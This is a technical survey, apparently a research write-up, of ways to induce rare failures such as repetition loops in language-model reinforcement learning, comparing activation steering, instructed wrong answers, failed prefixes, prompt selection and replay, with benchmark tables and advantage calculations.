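If steering produces a loop with probability s, and a normal rollout loops with probability p, the expected share of loops in a group is

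$$\frac{s+(G-1)p}{G}.$$

With groups of 16 rollouts and a natural loop rate of 0.5%, loops would make up 6.7% of rollouts if steering always worked and 3.6% if it worked half the time. *Qwen-Scope* does not report the group size or how often steering worked.

Steering that fails to cause a loop can harm training. If it makes the writing awkward but the answer happens to be correct in a group where most others are wrong, the rollout gets a positive advantage, and training makes the awkward text more likely. The team argued that poor fluency in steered text does not matter because the model learns to avoid that text instead of imitating it, but this is true only if the rollout gets a negative advantage. The published algorithm does not remove steered rollouts that fail to loop, but a trainer could detect them by running a loop detector on each steered answer, then replace them.

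The team may have avoided substantial extra sampling by switching off dynamic sampling. For comparison, DAPO in *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which used sparse autoencoders to choose training data, draws 384 candidate prompts to keep 128. With eight rollouts per prompt, it generates 3,072 answers for the 1,024 used in the update. Injected loops also reduce the need for dynamic sampling, since they turn saturated groups into mixed ones.

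Loops also slow training, however. A rollout successfully steered into a loop runs until it reaches the length limit, so a trainer that waits for every answer before updating will wait for the longest possible answer at every step.

### Results for repetition

The team trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Reinforcement learning started from a supervised fine-tuned version of each model. The comparison runs used DAPO with the same setup but no steered rollout. During training, the team measured the repeat ratio, which is the share of answers that looped, on about 10,000 held-out prompts.

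The repeat ratio dropped sharply early in training with steered rollouts and kept falling to a very low level in all three models. With DAPO alone, it fell slightly at best and stayed well above the ratio for steered rollouts throughout. *Qwen-Scope* plots these results but gives no rates in its text. The test uses 10,000 prompts, which is enough to detect a substantial fall in a rare failure. A rate of 0.1%, for example, would mean about ten loops and have a standard error of 0.03 percentage points.

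Penalising a steered model's loops reduced the loops that the policy produces without steering, as measured by the held-out test. The policy could instead have learned to reject some odd quality of steered text and kept looping in its own way.

### Results on other abilities

The team also tested the models on six benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. MMLU tests general knowledge, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MGSM contains school math problems in several languages. Scores on these five benchmarks are percentages of correct answers. The sixth, Flores, measures translation quality with the BLEU score.

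| Model | Training | MGSM | IFEval | LogiQA | HellaSwag | Flores | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Before RL | 46.80 | 42.29 | 34.62 | 39.66 | 28.47 | 41.78 |
| | DAPO | 46.48 | 40.10 | 36.12 | 39.99 | 29.44 | 41.83 |
| | DAPO + steered loops | 52.36 | 40.42 | 34.88 | 40.93 | 31.06 | 41.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before RL | 70.12 | 71.04 | 48.00 | 61.02 | 38.18 | 48.40 |
| | DAPO | 70.96 | 70.42 | 47.12 | 60.85 | 38.32 | 48.55 |
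| | DAPO + steered loops | 72.40 | 68.96 | 47.12 | 61.97 | 38.74 | 48.40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Before RL | 76.56 | 71.98 | 48.12 | 70.16 | 40.91 | 51.75 |
| | DAPO | 77.64 | 72.29 | 48.38 | 69.53 | 40.87 | 51.43 |
| | DAPO + steered loops | 82.40 | 71.25 | 48.75 | 69.21 | 40.84 | 52.23 |

Steered loops did better than DAPO alone in ten of the 18 comparisons, worse in seven and the same in one. Most differences were small. The clear exception was MGSM, where steered loops improved on the starting model by 5.56, 2.28 and 5.84 points across the three models, while DAPO alone changed the score by about one point or less.

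Fewer loops could explain part of the gain, since a model that loops on a mathematics problem never gives an answer. But they could explain the largest model's full gain of 5.84 points only if that model looped on at least 5.84% of MGSM problems before training. That is far above the rate of a rare failure, and *Qwen-Scope* gives no repeat ratio for MGSM.

The gain could also come from the saturated groups, where an injected loop gives the correct answers a positive advantage. The steered runs may have learned more from prompts the model already solved, regardless of any effect on looping. A comparison run that replaced the steered loops with ordinary wrong answers would help separate the two effects.

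IFEval scores fell on all three models, by 1.87, 2.08 and 0.73 points. DAPO alone also lowered them on the two smaller models, so steering can't explain the whole drop. Compared with DAPO alone, the steered run scored 0.32 points higher on the 1.7B model, 1.46 lower on the 8B and 1.04 lower on the 30B. These differences could be noise, since a score near 70% on a test of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

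Some IFEval prompts require the model to repeat the request before answering, which is one of the tasks that activates the repetition features. A model that had become less likely to repeat text, even when instructed to, would lose points on these prompts. Scores for each instruction type would show whether this happened, but the team published only the total.

### What a replication would need

*Qwen-Scope* has no appendix, so several important settings are missing. The Qwen team released the autoencoders, but nobody seems to have published code for the reinforcement learning experiment or a replication of it.

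The most obvious omission is α, though its value would mean little without the length of the vector d, because the size of the push is their product. The report also omits the layer and the number of features used. The algorithm takes a set of features as input, but the steering formula has a single direction. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (Zeng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives all these details for a related method, which adds steered rollouts to GRPO groups to find a wider range of solutions. The method scales every direction to length 1, sets α to 0.5 and steers at block 21, counting from zero. Of the eight rollouts per problem, two are unsteered and six are steered, two along each of three directions.

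Yao and colleagues set the steering strength, α, at 1.5 to 2 times a feature's original activation, a range that increased repetition without making the output collapse. These values can't simply be carried over to loops, which may need stronger steering. For rare-negative augmentation, a developer could start low and raise α until most steered answers loop. Going much further risks producing gibberish unlike a natural loop.

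A second difficulty is that the team trained the autoencoders for these three models on their base versions, whereas reinforcement learning started from fine-tuned ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested one of the autoencoders on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and found that it explained only about half of the variance in the model's activations at the last layer. Features can still be useful for steering, since intervening on selected features in the same work changed the model's behaviour in all 30 cases tested. A developer who wants a closer match can use the autoencoders from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which were built for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.

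The policy also changes during reinforcement learning, while the published algorithm takes the features as a fixed input. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, argue that a fixed direction suits a behaviour that is stable over time but can become misaligned with a changing model. Their method steers a model towards the way it reasons when given a hint, and adjusts the direction at every training step. Loops may be stable enough not to need this. A developer could check by tracking how often steered rollouts loop during training. If the share falls, either the direction no longer matches the model or the policy has learned to counteract the steering, and the model may still loop without steering.

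The reward for a loop is also missing, and the whole method depends on it. If a loop gets the same reward as any other wrong answer, a group whose normal rollouts are all wrong has no differences in reward, and the model learns nothing from the injected loop. *DeLoop* (2026) shows how much the choice of penalty can matter in a related problem, where agents built on Qwen3-8B get stuck repeating actions. Training with GRPO and a penalty on every looping action reduced the share of runs that looped to 15.0%, compared with 47.3% when training used a single loop-related reward for the whole episode.

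The Qwen team also does not describe how it detected loops, and a simple detector can miss many of them. The one in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) takes a 100-character stretch from near the end of an answer and flags the answer if that stretch appears at least three more times. This catches short, exact loops but not long cycles or paraphrased repetition. If the Qwen detector had similar limits, some of the measured improvement could be a shift towards loops it did not count.

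It is also unclear whether the denominator of DAPO's ratio for the steered rollout came from the model with or without steering. Suppose the token that starts a loop has a probability of 0.9 with steering and 0.01 without. If the denominator uses the steered probability, the ratio starts at about 0.011, far below DAPO's usual lower limit of 0.8, so clipping removes the gradient that would make the token less likely. If it uses the unsteered probability, the ratio starts at 1 and the full gradient applies, but the objective doesn't correct for the text having come from a different distribution.

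Finally, the team reports no repeated training runs. This is a minor problem for the repeat ratio, where all three models showed a large difference in the same direction. It matters more for the benchmarks, since two runs of the same method could easily differ by about a point.

### Simpler ways to make a model loop

The experiment compared injecting steered loops with injecting none, so it can't show whether sparse autoencoders were necessary. They were convenient for the Qwen team, which had already trained them on 0.5 billion tokens of pretraining data, according to Alibaba Cloud. Training them may be expensive for other developers. *Teach the Way It Thinks* reports that training an autoencoder for a single layer of Qwen3-1.7B took 116 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s.

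A developer can also steer a model without an autoencoder. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) finds a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of highly repetitive sequences from that of less repetitive ones. Adding this direction reduces repetition, so subtracting it should increase repetition. A developer could try the same on a language model with a few hundred looping and normal answers. The direction would probably be less specific than a single autoencoder feature, but this may not matter when the only aim is to produce a loop.

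Loops can also be made without a model. To calibrate their repetition score, Yao and colleagues created 5,500 repetitive texts from a chat dataset by copying one, two or five tokens over and over, or by repeating a whole answer five times. A trainer could extend a normal rollout in the same way until it reached the length limit. Such text might be too artificial to affect natural loops, and there is some evidence that the source of a negative example matters. *Save Your Saturated Data* compared three ways of constructing wrong answers for mathematics training. All three restored differences in reward, but answers that the model generated in full led to the best average scores. The source may matter less for loops, because copied text already contains the repetition that training is meant to penalise.

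## Inducing failures with instructions, prompts, prefixes and replay

A developer can produce failures without editing a model's activations by asking for a failure, starting the model partway into one, choosing prompts that tend to cause it, or reusing failures the model wrote earlier. These methods require only the ability to sample from the policy and train it. The main experiments measure how many mathematics problems the trained model solves, not how often it loops or switches language, so they are better evidence about what makes a failing answer useful in training than about how to remove a particular rare failure.

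### Instructing the model to fail

The simplest method is to ask the model for a bad answer. *Save Your Saturated Data* asked for solutions based on a plausible misconception and told the model not to mention the misconception. The trainer first samples eight answers to each problem and keeps the problems on which all eight are correct. It then appends the request to each of these problems, samples two wrong answers from the current policy, and combines them with six normal ones for a GRPO update. With rewards of 1 and 0, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and each correct one +0.58.

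The experiment used about 4,300 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with instructed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.15 | 28.93 | 31.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.76 | 38.74 | 41.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.98 | 24.97 | 25.63 |

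GRPO alone could still improve the models because eight correct answers are a loose test of saturation. A problem that a model gets wrong 5% of the time passes that test 66% of the time, so some natural errors still occurred during training.

The gain for the smallest model is the best supported. Over three training runs with different random seeds, it averaged 29.38 with GRPO and 32.04 with instructed wrong answers, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.60. The gain on Llama, 0.66 points, is about the size of those standard deviations.

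Instruction following did not improve consistently. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, Qwen3-4B gained 3.8 points over GRPO, but Qwen3-1.7B lost 1.4 on average over the three seeds and Llama lost 5.2. The Qwen team's steered runs also lost points on this test.

The method also beat GRPO when only some of the training problems were saturated. Across training sets with different shares of saturated problems, the gain ranged from 1.81 points, when 40% were saturated, to 3.09. In these runs the trainer added wrong answers only to the saturated groups.

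Instructed failures take little extra compute to generate. The two wrong answers replace two normal ones, so the number of rollouts per update stays the same, and the only extra sampling is the initial check for saturation. The trainer has to remove the instruction from the prompt before the update; otherwise, the update would penalise the model for following it. But removing the instruction makes the wrong answers off-policy, because the model generated them from a different prompt.

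Instructing a model to fail suits failures that it can produce on request. For code-switching, the instruction could ask for a few Korean words in the middle of an English answer. Endless repetition may be harder to induce, since a model told to repeat itself may stop after a few lines or announce what it is doing. If it announces the repetition, the model could learn to avoid the announcement instead of the loop. A developer could check for such differences by sampling a few hundred instructed failures and comparing them with natural ones.

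### Why different rewards were not enough

An injected wrong answer makes the rewards in a saturated group differ and gives the trainer faulty text to penalise. *Save Your Saturated Data* also tested methods that restored the differences in reward with less faulty text or none. The table gives the average benchmark scores.

| Addition to a saturated group | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO) | 28.93 | 38.74 |
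| Correct solutions with a wrong final answer swapped in | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Solutions that continue from a given opening to a chosen wrong answer | 30.29 | 37.31 |
| Entire wrong solutions written on instruction | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Two zero rewards with no text | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Three zero rewards with no text | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Replacing a correct solution's final answer with a wrong one did worse than adding nothing. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it penalised the sound reasoning before the wrong answer as heavily as the answer itself. In a group with six correct solutions and two edited ones, the total upward push on the sound reasoning (6 × 0.58) cancels the downward push (2 × 1.73). The remaining signal falls on the last few tokens and only teaches the model not to write a wrong number after a correct derivation, which it seldom did anyway.

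The edited answers made Qwen3-4B worse at mathematics, whereas cancellation would explain only a lack of progress. The model scored 54.2 on MATH500, compared with 70.6 under GRPO, and 4.0 on the harder 2025 AIME, compared with 27.4. The damage was mostly confined to mathematics, and the score on one of the instruction-following tests rose from 28.0 to 34.8. One possible cause is that a few inserted digits dominated the updates, since tokens with very low probability under the model produce larger gradients than those with high probability.

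Zero-reward padding adds no text at all. When all G rollouts are correct, the trainer pretends that the group also contained k rollouts with a reward of 0 and recomputes the mean and standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, the advantage of each real rollout becomes

$$\hat{A}_+ = \sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}}.$$

For a group of eight, the advantage is 0.33 with one added zero, 0.47 with two, 0.58 with three and 0.97 with eight. A larger advantage did not produce a better model. On Qwen3-4B, the average scores for these four settings were 36.60, 32.90, 35.87 and 32.36, all below GRPO's 38.74.

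A short calculation shows why padding is a poor remedy for rare failures. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average direction in parameter space that makes a correct answer more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ the same for a failure that occurs with probability p. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the two directions balance when weighted by how often each outcome occurs:

$$(1-p)\,\bar{s}_+ + p\,\bar{s}_- = 0.$$

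A padded group contains only correct answers, each with the advantage $\hat{A}_+$. At the first update on a batch, its expected push is therefore

$$\hat{A}_+\,\bar{s}_+ = -\hat{A}_+\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\bar{s}_-.$$

This pushes against the failure, but only in proportion to p, the same weakness as in ordinary training. With two added zeros and p = 0.1%, the coefficient on $\bar{s}_-$ is about −0.0005. The rest of the update is noise, because the trainer reinforces whichever eight correct answers it happened to sample. Two injected failures in a group of eight produce a coefficient of −0.43 regardless of p, but this coefficient applies to the injected text, and its effect may carry over only partly to the policy's own failures.

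On Qwen3-1.7B, padding with three zeros came within a point of the instructed failures, so the evidence for using coherent wrong answers comes largely from single runs of Qwen3-4B. The differences in those runs were large, and the order of the results matches the calculation's prediction. The penalised text needs to contain the mistake and should preferably contain little else.

Useful differences can also come from ranking correct solutions against each other. Adding a reward model's score to the correctness reward does this, and it brought Qwen3-4B to 40.24. This could help a developer who wants to get more out of saturated problems, but it would help against a rare failure only if the scores correlated with that failure.

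The amount of sound text in a penalised answer also matters for artificial loops. Suppose a developer makes a loop by taking a normal answer of 1,000 tokens and copying its last sentence until the answer reaches 20,000 tokens. Training penalises the sound opening too, but DAPO weights all tokens equally, so the opening gets only 5% of the weight. By contrast, in a mathematics solution with a swapped final answer, nearly all of the penalised text is sound.

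### Starting from a failed prefix

Another method begins with a real failure and asks the model to continue from partway through it. Kim, Shrestha and Ross (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They proceeded as follows:

1. They sampled 32 answers to each question in two mathematics datasets and randomly chose 1,000 questions on which exactly 31 of the answers were correct.
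2. They cut the one wrong answer to each question at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, which gave nine possible openings, or prefixes.
3. They sampled 32 continuations from each prefix and measured how many reached the correct answer.
4. For each question, they kept the prefix from which about half the continuations succeeded.
5. They trained the model with GRPO, using groups of 16 rollouts that all started from the chosen prefix.

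If q is the question, S(q) its set of prefixes and a(q, s) the share of correct continuations from prefix s, step 4 selects

$$s^{(q)} = \arg\min_{s\in S(q)}\,|a(q,s)-\tau|, \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

A target error rate of one half maximizes the variance of the rewards. Raising the error rate from 1 in 32 to one half increases the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.17 to 0.5, and the share of groups of 16 that contain both errors and successes rises from about 40% to nearly all.

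Training with the prefixes raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 43.4%, while training on the same 1,000 questions without them left it at 40.7%. A third run used 1,000 questions that the model solved half the time and reached 43.2%, so the prefixes made nearly solved questions about as useful as questions of medium difficulty. The success rate targeted when choosing prefixes made little difference to accuracy. A target of 25% led to 43.3%, though with more updates, and a target of 75% led to 43.1%.

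The trainer treats the prefix as part of the prompt, so the update changes the probability of what comes after the mistake. This should make the model better at recovering from the mistake, but unlike penalising an injected failure, it does not directly make the mistake less likely.

Kim and colleagues tested recovery on 176 questions that each of their four models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They took one of a model's own wrong answers to each question, kept the first 30%, and sampled 32 continuations. They did the same with correct answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct.

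| Training | From the question alone | After 30% of a wrong answer | After 30% of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 35.5 | 67.5 |
| Nearly solved questions | 60.9 | 38.7 | 70.2 |
| Questions of medium difficulty | 63.3 | 40.8 | 73.4 |
| Failed prefixes | 65.2 | 53.7 | 70.2 |

Continuing from a bad start lowered the prefix-trained model's accuracy by 11.5 points and each of the other models' by more than 22. The model trained on medium questions had a similar overall accuracy to the prefix-trained model but recovered no better than the untrained one, so the better recovery seems to come from training on prefixes. Part of the difference could instead arise because each model continued its own wrong answers, and the prefix-trained model may have made milder mistakes.

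The same training reduced the benefit of a correct start, which added 5.0 points for the prefix-trained model, compared with 10.1 for the model trained on medium questions. A model that has learned to revise its earlier steps will sometimes abandon good ones. Similarly, a model trained to break out of loops may cut off legitimate repetition, such as a long table.

Preparing prefixes takes a lot of compute. Sampling 32 answers to each of the about 47,800 questions in the two datasets produces 1.5 million answers, and choosing among nine prefixes for each of 1,000 questions took another 288,000 continuations. Rarer failures take longer to find, and at a rate of 0.1%, each natural failure takes about 1,000 answers. Each failure can then supply many training rollouts, and a developer could save compute by testing fewer prefixes per question.

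The prefixes also go out of date. Accuracy stopped improving after 400 updates, even with another 400 on the same prefixes. Kim and colleagues then went back to the model at 400 updates and looked for a new failure on each question, making up to 128 attempts. They found none on 440 of the 1,000 questions. With new prefixes for the other 560, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, to 44.0%, in a single run.

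This method suits failures that build up gradually and that the model can still recover from. For example, a prefix could end after the second or third repetition in a loop, and the reward could favour continuations that stop repeating and finish the answer. The published experiment probably contained no endless loops, because Kim and colleagues excluded any question whose wrong answer ran past the 6,000-token limit. Such an answer can't be judged right or wrong, but a developer training against loops would want to keep it.

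Some failures can't be undone once they appear. If one stray Korean word makes an answer a failure, the policy gains nothing by recovering from a prefix that already contains one. The prefix would have to end just before the switch to Korean, at a point where the model still has a substantial chance of staying in the right language.

### Choosing prompts on which the failure is likelier

If failures cluster on certain prompts, a developer who finds those prompts and trains on them will get failures from ordinary sampling. The policy then generates every answer in response to a prompt a user might write, so the trainer has no off-policy text to handle.

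Finding failure-prone prompts takes two rounds of sampling, because some prompts will show a failure by chance in the first. Suppose a developer samples eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts. If every prompt has a 0.5% failure rate, about 390 will show at least one failure. Those 390 will still have a 0.5% failure rate in the second round, so selecting them won't have helped. But if 100 of the prompts fail half the time and the others never do, the first round will find nearly all of the 100, and about half of their answers in the second round will be failures. The first round requires 80,000 answers, roughly as many as ten steps of the published DAPO run.

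The developer may already suspect which prompts are more likely to trigger the failure. Deng and colleagues, for example, found that code-switching into Chinese was more common on Thai and Arabic prompts. A set of prompts selected this way also needs some ordinary prompts, so that the model does not learn to avoid the failure only on one narrow kind of request.

In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just two selected prompts, a hard one that the model solved about once in eight attempts and an easy one that it failed about once in eight. With groups of eight, a single success on the hard prompt gets an advantage of +2.65 and a single failure on the easy prompt gets −2.65, so each update can strongly reinforce a correct response and strongly discourage an incorrect one. In about a third of groups, the attempts all succeed or all fail, and the group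 contributes nothing to the update.

They measured Pass@8, the percentage of problems for which at least one of eight answers is correct. After training on their pair of prompts, the model scored 22.2% on AIME 2025. The baseline, GRPO on the two prompts for which the model's accuracy had varied most in earlier training, scored 16.8%. But the untrained model scored 21.5%, so most of the difference arose because the baseline made the model worse. Ordinary training on 1,209 prompts reached 25.2%.

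Other pairs give the selection rule more support. On AIME 2025, three more pairs of one easy and one hard prompt scored 23.3%, 26.5% and 27.7%, while the three pairs chosen for high variance scored between 16.2% and 17.1%. The hard prompts came from AIME 2025, which may have helped on that test, but the easy-and-hard pairs also did better than the high-variance pairs on another contest.

Pang and colleagues also changed the reward, and that part of their result is harder to accept. They gave a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −λ, with λ = 100, in order to strengthen the penalty. GRPO's normalisation removes this change. If a share c of the group is correct, the advantage of a wrong answer is

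$$\hat{A}_- = \frac{-(1+\lambda)\,c}{(1+\lambda)\sqrt{c(1-c)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{c}{1-c}},$$

which does not depend on λ. Yet on the same two prompts, Pass@8 was 16.3% with plain GRPO and 22.2% with λ = 100.

Pang and colleagues suggest that the larger penalty makes the calculation more robust to a small constant, $10^{-6}$, which the software adds to the standard deviation. With one failure in eight, the standard deviation is 0.66 even when λ = 1, so the constant changes the advantages by only about two parts in a million. The gap of 5.9 points more likely comes from chance differences between runs or a set-up difference that the formula leaves out. If chance alone can produce a gap this large, comparing any single pair of prompts with the baseline gives weak evidence.

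The experiment also doesn't closely match the problem of rare failures. Prompts that fail once in eight attempts are easy to find when the failure is a wrong answer, but they may not exist when the failure is a loop with an average rate of 0.1%.

Altering prompts or sampling settings is less precise than selecting prompts. *Save Your Saturated Data* tried adding irrelevant information to each problem, rephrasing it, and raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5. These changes moved the average score by −1.5 to +0.8 points relative to GRPO, and none of the three helped both Qwen models. Mixed-CUTS, which samples tokens uniformly after an opening stretch to make answers more varied, raised Qwen3-1.7B's score to 30.91 but lowered Llama's to 17.35, well below the untrained model's score.

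These interventions make answers more varied without targeting any particular failure. To target loops, a developer could sample one rollout per group at a low temperature. Looping was most common at temperature zero in the tests by Pipis and colleagues, so these rollouts might contain loops that resemble the ones users see.

### Replaying stored failures

Ordinary training uses a natural failure for one batch of updates and then discards it. A replay method stores the failure and uses it again, for instance by adding it to the group the next time its prompt comes up. In a run with 8,192 rollouts per step and a failure rate of 0.1%, about 800 failures would accumulate over 100 steps without any extra sampling. The model would have produced them without instructions or steering, which avoids the question of whether induced failures resemble natural ones.

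Sampling stored failures at random is unlikely to work well. *Learning from Failures* (2026) warns that training indiscriminately on all failed answers shifts the training data severely away from the policy's own distribution and makes learning inefficient. The shift occurs because the policy becomes less likely to produce the stored answers as it changes, so training goes toward correcting mistakes the model no longer makes.

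The second round of the prefix experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly stored failures go out of date. After 400 updates, Kim and colleagues could not find a new failure for 44% of their questions. The model may never have failed often on some of those questions, since a model with a true error rate of 1% on a question has a 28% chance of answering it correctly 128 times in a row. Even so, many failures stored at the start of that run would have been out of date by then.

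Random replay would also draw few rare failures such as loops, because ordinary errors would outnumber them in the store just as they do in a normal batch. The trainer therefore needs a detector that labels failures by type, so that it can replay only the loops.

The trainer could also check whether a stored failure is still relevant. The current policy can compute the probability of an existing text in one pass, without generating anything, and the trainer could drop a failure whose probability has fallen far below what it was when the model wrote it. This check takes much less compute than sampling new answers. However, a policy that no longer writes one particular loop may still write others.

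*Learning from Failures* proposes a different use for stored answers, which it calls correction-oriented replay. The trainer prompts the policy with a question and an earlier answer, and the policy writes a refined answer. The policy trains on these refinements together with ordinary rollouts. The paper argues that GRPO penalises all failures in the same way and gives no information about how to improve, while a successful correction connects a specific error to a right answer.

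As with failed prefixes, the policy generates the text that the trainer scores, and the old failure serves only as context. Including the failed answer lengthens the prompt, and a loop of 20,000 tokens would add a lot of computation. The method also seems better suited to faulty reasoning than to loops, because the model can learn something about the problem from a corrected derivation, while correcting a loop usually just means stopping.

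### Comparing ways to generate failures

The table also includes steering, the only method in it with evidence that it reduces a rare failure. The other methods' scores come from different models and tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Access needed | Distance from the policy's own distribution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing failure-prone prompts | Sampling and a failure detector | None for the answers, but the mix of prompts changes | Better than high-variance prompts in mathematics, with failure rates near 1 in 8 (Pang and colleagues) |
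| Starting from a failed prefix | Sampling from a partial answer, and a natural failure for each prompt | The continuation is on-policy, but its starting point is rare and can go out of date | Accuracy of 43.4%, compared with 40.7% without prefixes; much better recovery (Kim and colleagues) |
| Replaying stored failures | Saved rollouts and a failure detector | Small at first, then grows as the policy changes | A warning that indiscriminate use causes severe distribution shift (*Learning from Failures*) |
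| Instructing the model to fail | Sampling with a modified prompt | Moderate: the same model answering a different prompt | Gains over GRPO of 2.6 and 2.5 points on two Qwen3 models and 0.7 on Llama (*Save Your Saturated Data*) |
| Swapping in a wrong final answer | Editing of finished rollouts | Large at the edited tokens | Losses of 1.2 and 5.4 points on the two Qwen3 models (*Save Your Saturated Data*) |
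| Zero-reward padding | The advantage calculation | None, since it adds no text | Mixed: up to 1.8 points above GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, 2.1 to 6.4 below on Qwen3-4B (*Save Your Saturated Data*) |
| Steering | Internal activations and a suitable direction | Depends on the strength of the steering | Much less looping in three Qwen3 models than with DAPO alone, as *Qwen-Scope* reports |

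## Scoring injected failures and using them in the update

An injected failure is text that the policy would rarely write, so the trainer has to decide how much weight to give it, which model's probabilities to use, what reward to assign and which tokens to penalise. Published experiments test few of these choices directly, but simple calculations show where each can go wrong.

### How much one injected failure counts

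Suppose that the failure rate p is 0.5% and each group has 16 rollouts. Ordinary sampling produces Gp = 0.08 failures per group on average. Injecting one into every group makes failures as common as if their rate were 1/G, or 6.25%. The injected failures therefore carry

$$\frac{1/G}{p} = \frac{1}{Gp} = 12.5$$

times the natural weight of the failure. The factor is 6.25 when p is 1% and 62.5 when it is 0.1%.

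In the two-outcome model used earlier, ordinary training lowers the failure's logit at a rate roughly proportional to the failure rate p. Injecting a failure into every group lowers it at a rate of (1 − p)/G, which hardly changes as p falls. The failure rate then halves every G ln 2, or about 11, units of training (steps times learning rate), whereas ordinary training takes 200 units to halve a failure rate of 0.5%. This is the best case, because it treats injected and natural failures as the same outcome.

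An exact importance weight would remove the whole gain in speed. If failures make up a share $\hat{p}$ of the training data, the weights are

$$w_{\text{failure}} = \frac{p}{\hat{p}}, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = \frac{1-p}{1-\hat{p}}.$$

With $\hat{p}$ = 1/16, the failure gets a weight of 0.08 and every other rollout gets 1.061. The failure is one of 16 rollouts, so its share of the total weight is 0.08/16 = 0.5%, which is its natural rate. Halving that rate takes 200 units again.

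The weighted version still lowers the variance while keeping the average effect on the update the same. Under ordinary sampling, 92.3% of groups contain no failure, and in the rest, failures get at least a sixteenth of the weight. Weighted injection gives the failure 0.5% of the weight in every group.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, used these weights to estimate how well a fixed policy performs when rare accidents affect its reward. The accidents did not depend on the policy's actions, and a simulator could make them more frequent. In one test, the policy ran a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once in 1,460 days. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days and corrected for the change. Its estimates converged quickly, while the standard method's were noisy and took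 much longer to reach the same value.

Frank and colleagues wanted an accurate estimate of the harm the accidents cause. A developer who injects loops already knows that loops are bad and wants their rate to fall faster than it would under the original objective, so the extra emphasis on failures is intentional. However, without the importance weight, the trainer in effect minimises log p instead of the failure rate p. Since log p has no lower limit, training keeps pushing the rate down after the failure has practically disappeared. A developer who wants a smaller boost can inject failures into only some groups. Injecting into one group in four boosts the push against the failure by a factor of about 3 at p = 0.5%.

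For real text, the trainer can't compute the exact weight from p, because p is the combined probability of every possible failure and the injected one is a particular text. The weight of a text is a product over its tokens,

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,\,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{steered}}(o_t\mid q,\,o_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{steered}}$ is the steered model that wrote it. The documentation of verl, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, also applies importance sampling over whole trajectories when another policy produced the data. Over a long answer the product becomes useless. If each of 1,000 tokens is just 1% less likely under the policy, the weight is about 0.00004.

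Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, handle such products when fine-tuning on answers from another model. They add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, clip both the token ratios and the final weight, and can give all tokens in a block the same weight. After later reinforcement learning, their method raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 13.1% to 38.3%. But the fine-tuning data were correct answers to imitate, so this result is not evidence about penalties.

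They also describe an optional penalty on failed answers, scaled by the weight of the whole answer, so that it is largest for failures the policy might write. A developer could also use this quantity as a filter by generating several loops, comparing their average log ratio per token, and training on the one most likely under the unsteered policy.

### Steering off or on during the update

DAPO's ratio compares a token's current probability with its probability at sampling. For a steered rollout, the trainer can compute each probability with steering on or off. The table uses the earlier example of a token that starts a loop, which has a probability of 0.01 without steering and 0.9 with it.

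| Current probability | Sampling probability | Starting ratio | Effect on the token that starts the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering off | Steering off | 1 | The unsteered policy becomes less likely to choose it |
| Steering off | Steering on | 0.011 | Clipping removes the gradient |
| Steering on | Steering on | 1 | The steered model becomes less likely to choose it |

The mixed version is the true importance ratio, but clipping makes it a poor choice. With DAPO's lower limit of 0.8, the update pushes down only tokens whose probability under the policy is at least 0.8 times their probability under the steered model. These are mostly the sound opening and the later repetitions, which the policy would also produce once a loop had started. Such an update might teach the policy to leave a loop but would do little to stop it from entering one.

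Keeping steering on throughout resembles preventative steering, a technique from supervised fine-tuning. A developer who has to train on data that would teach an unwanted trait adds the trait's direction to the activations during training and stops adding it afterwards. Because the steering already supplies the trait, training shifts the parameters less towards it.

Penalising a steered loop only partly resembles preventative steering, which makes text that shows the trait more likely while steering is on. The penalty makes the loop less likely, so training would have to change the parameters to counteract the steering. The change might shift the activations in the opposite direction at all times, which would reduce natural loops but perhaps also legitimate copying. It might instead take effect only when the repetition features are unusually strong, which could also help because those features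 are strong in natural loops too. Or it might counteract only the artificial steering and have no effect on the finished model. Sampling from the trained model with steering off would show whether the benefit carries over.

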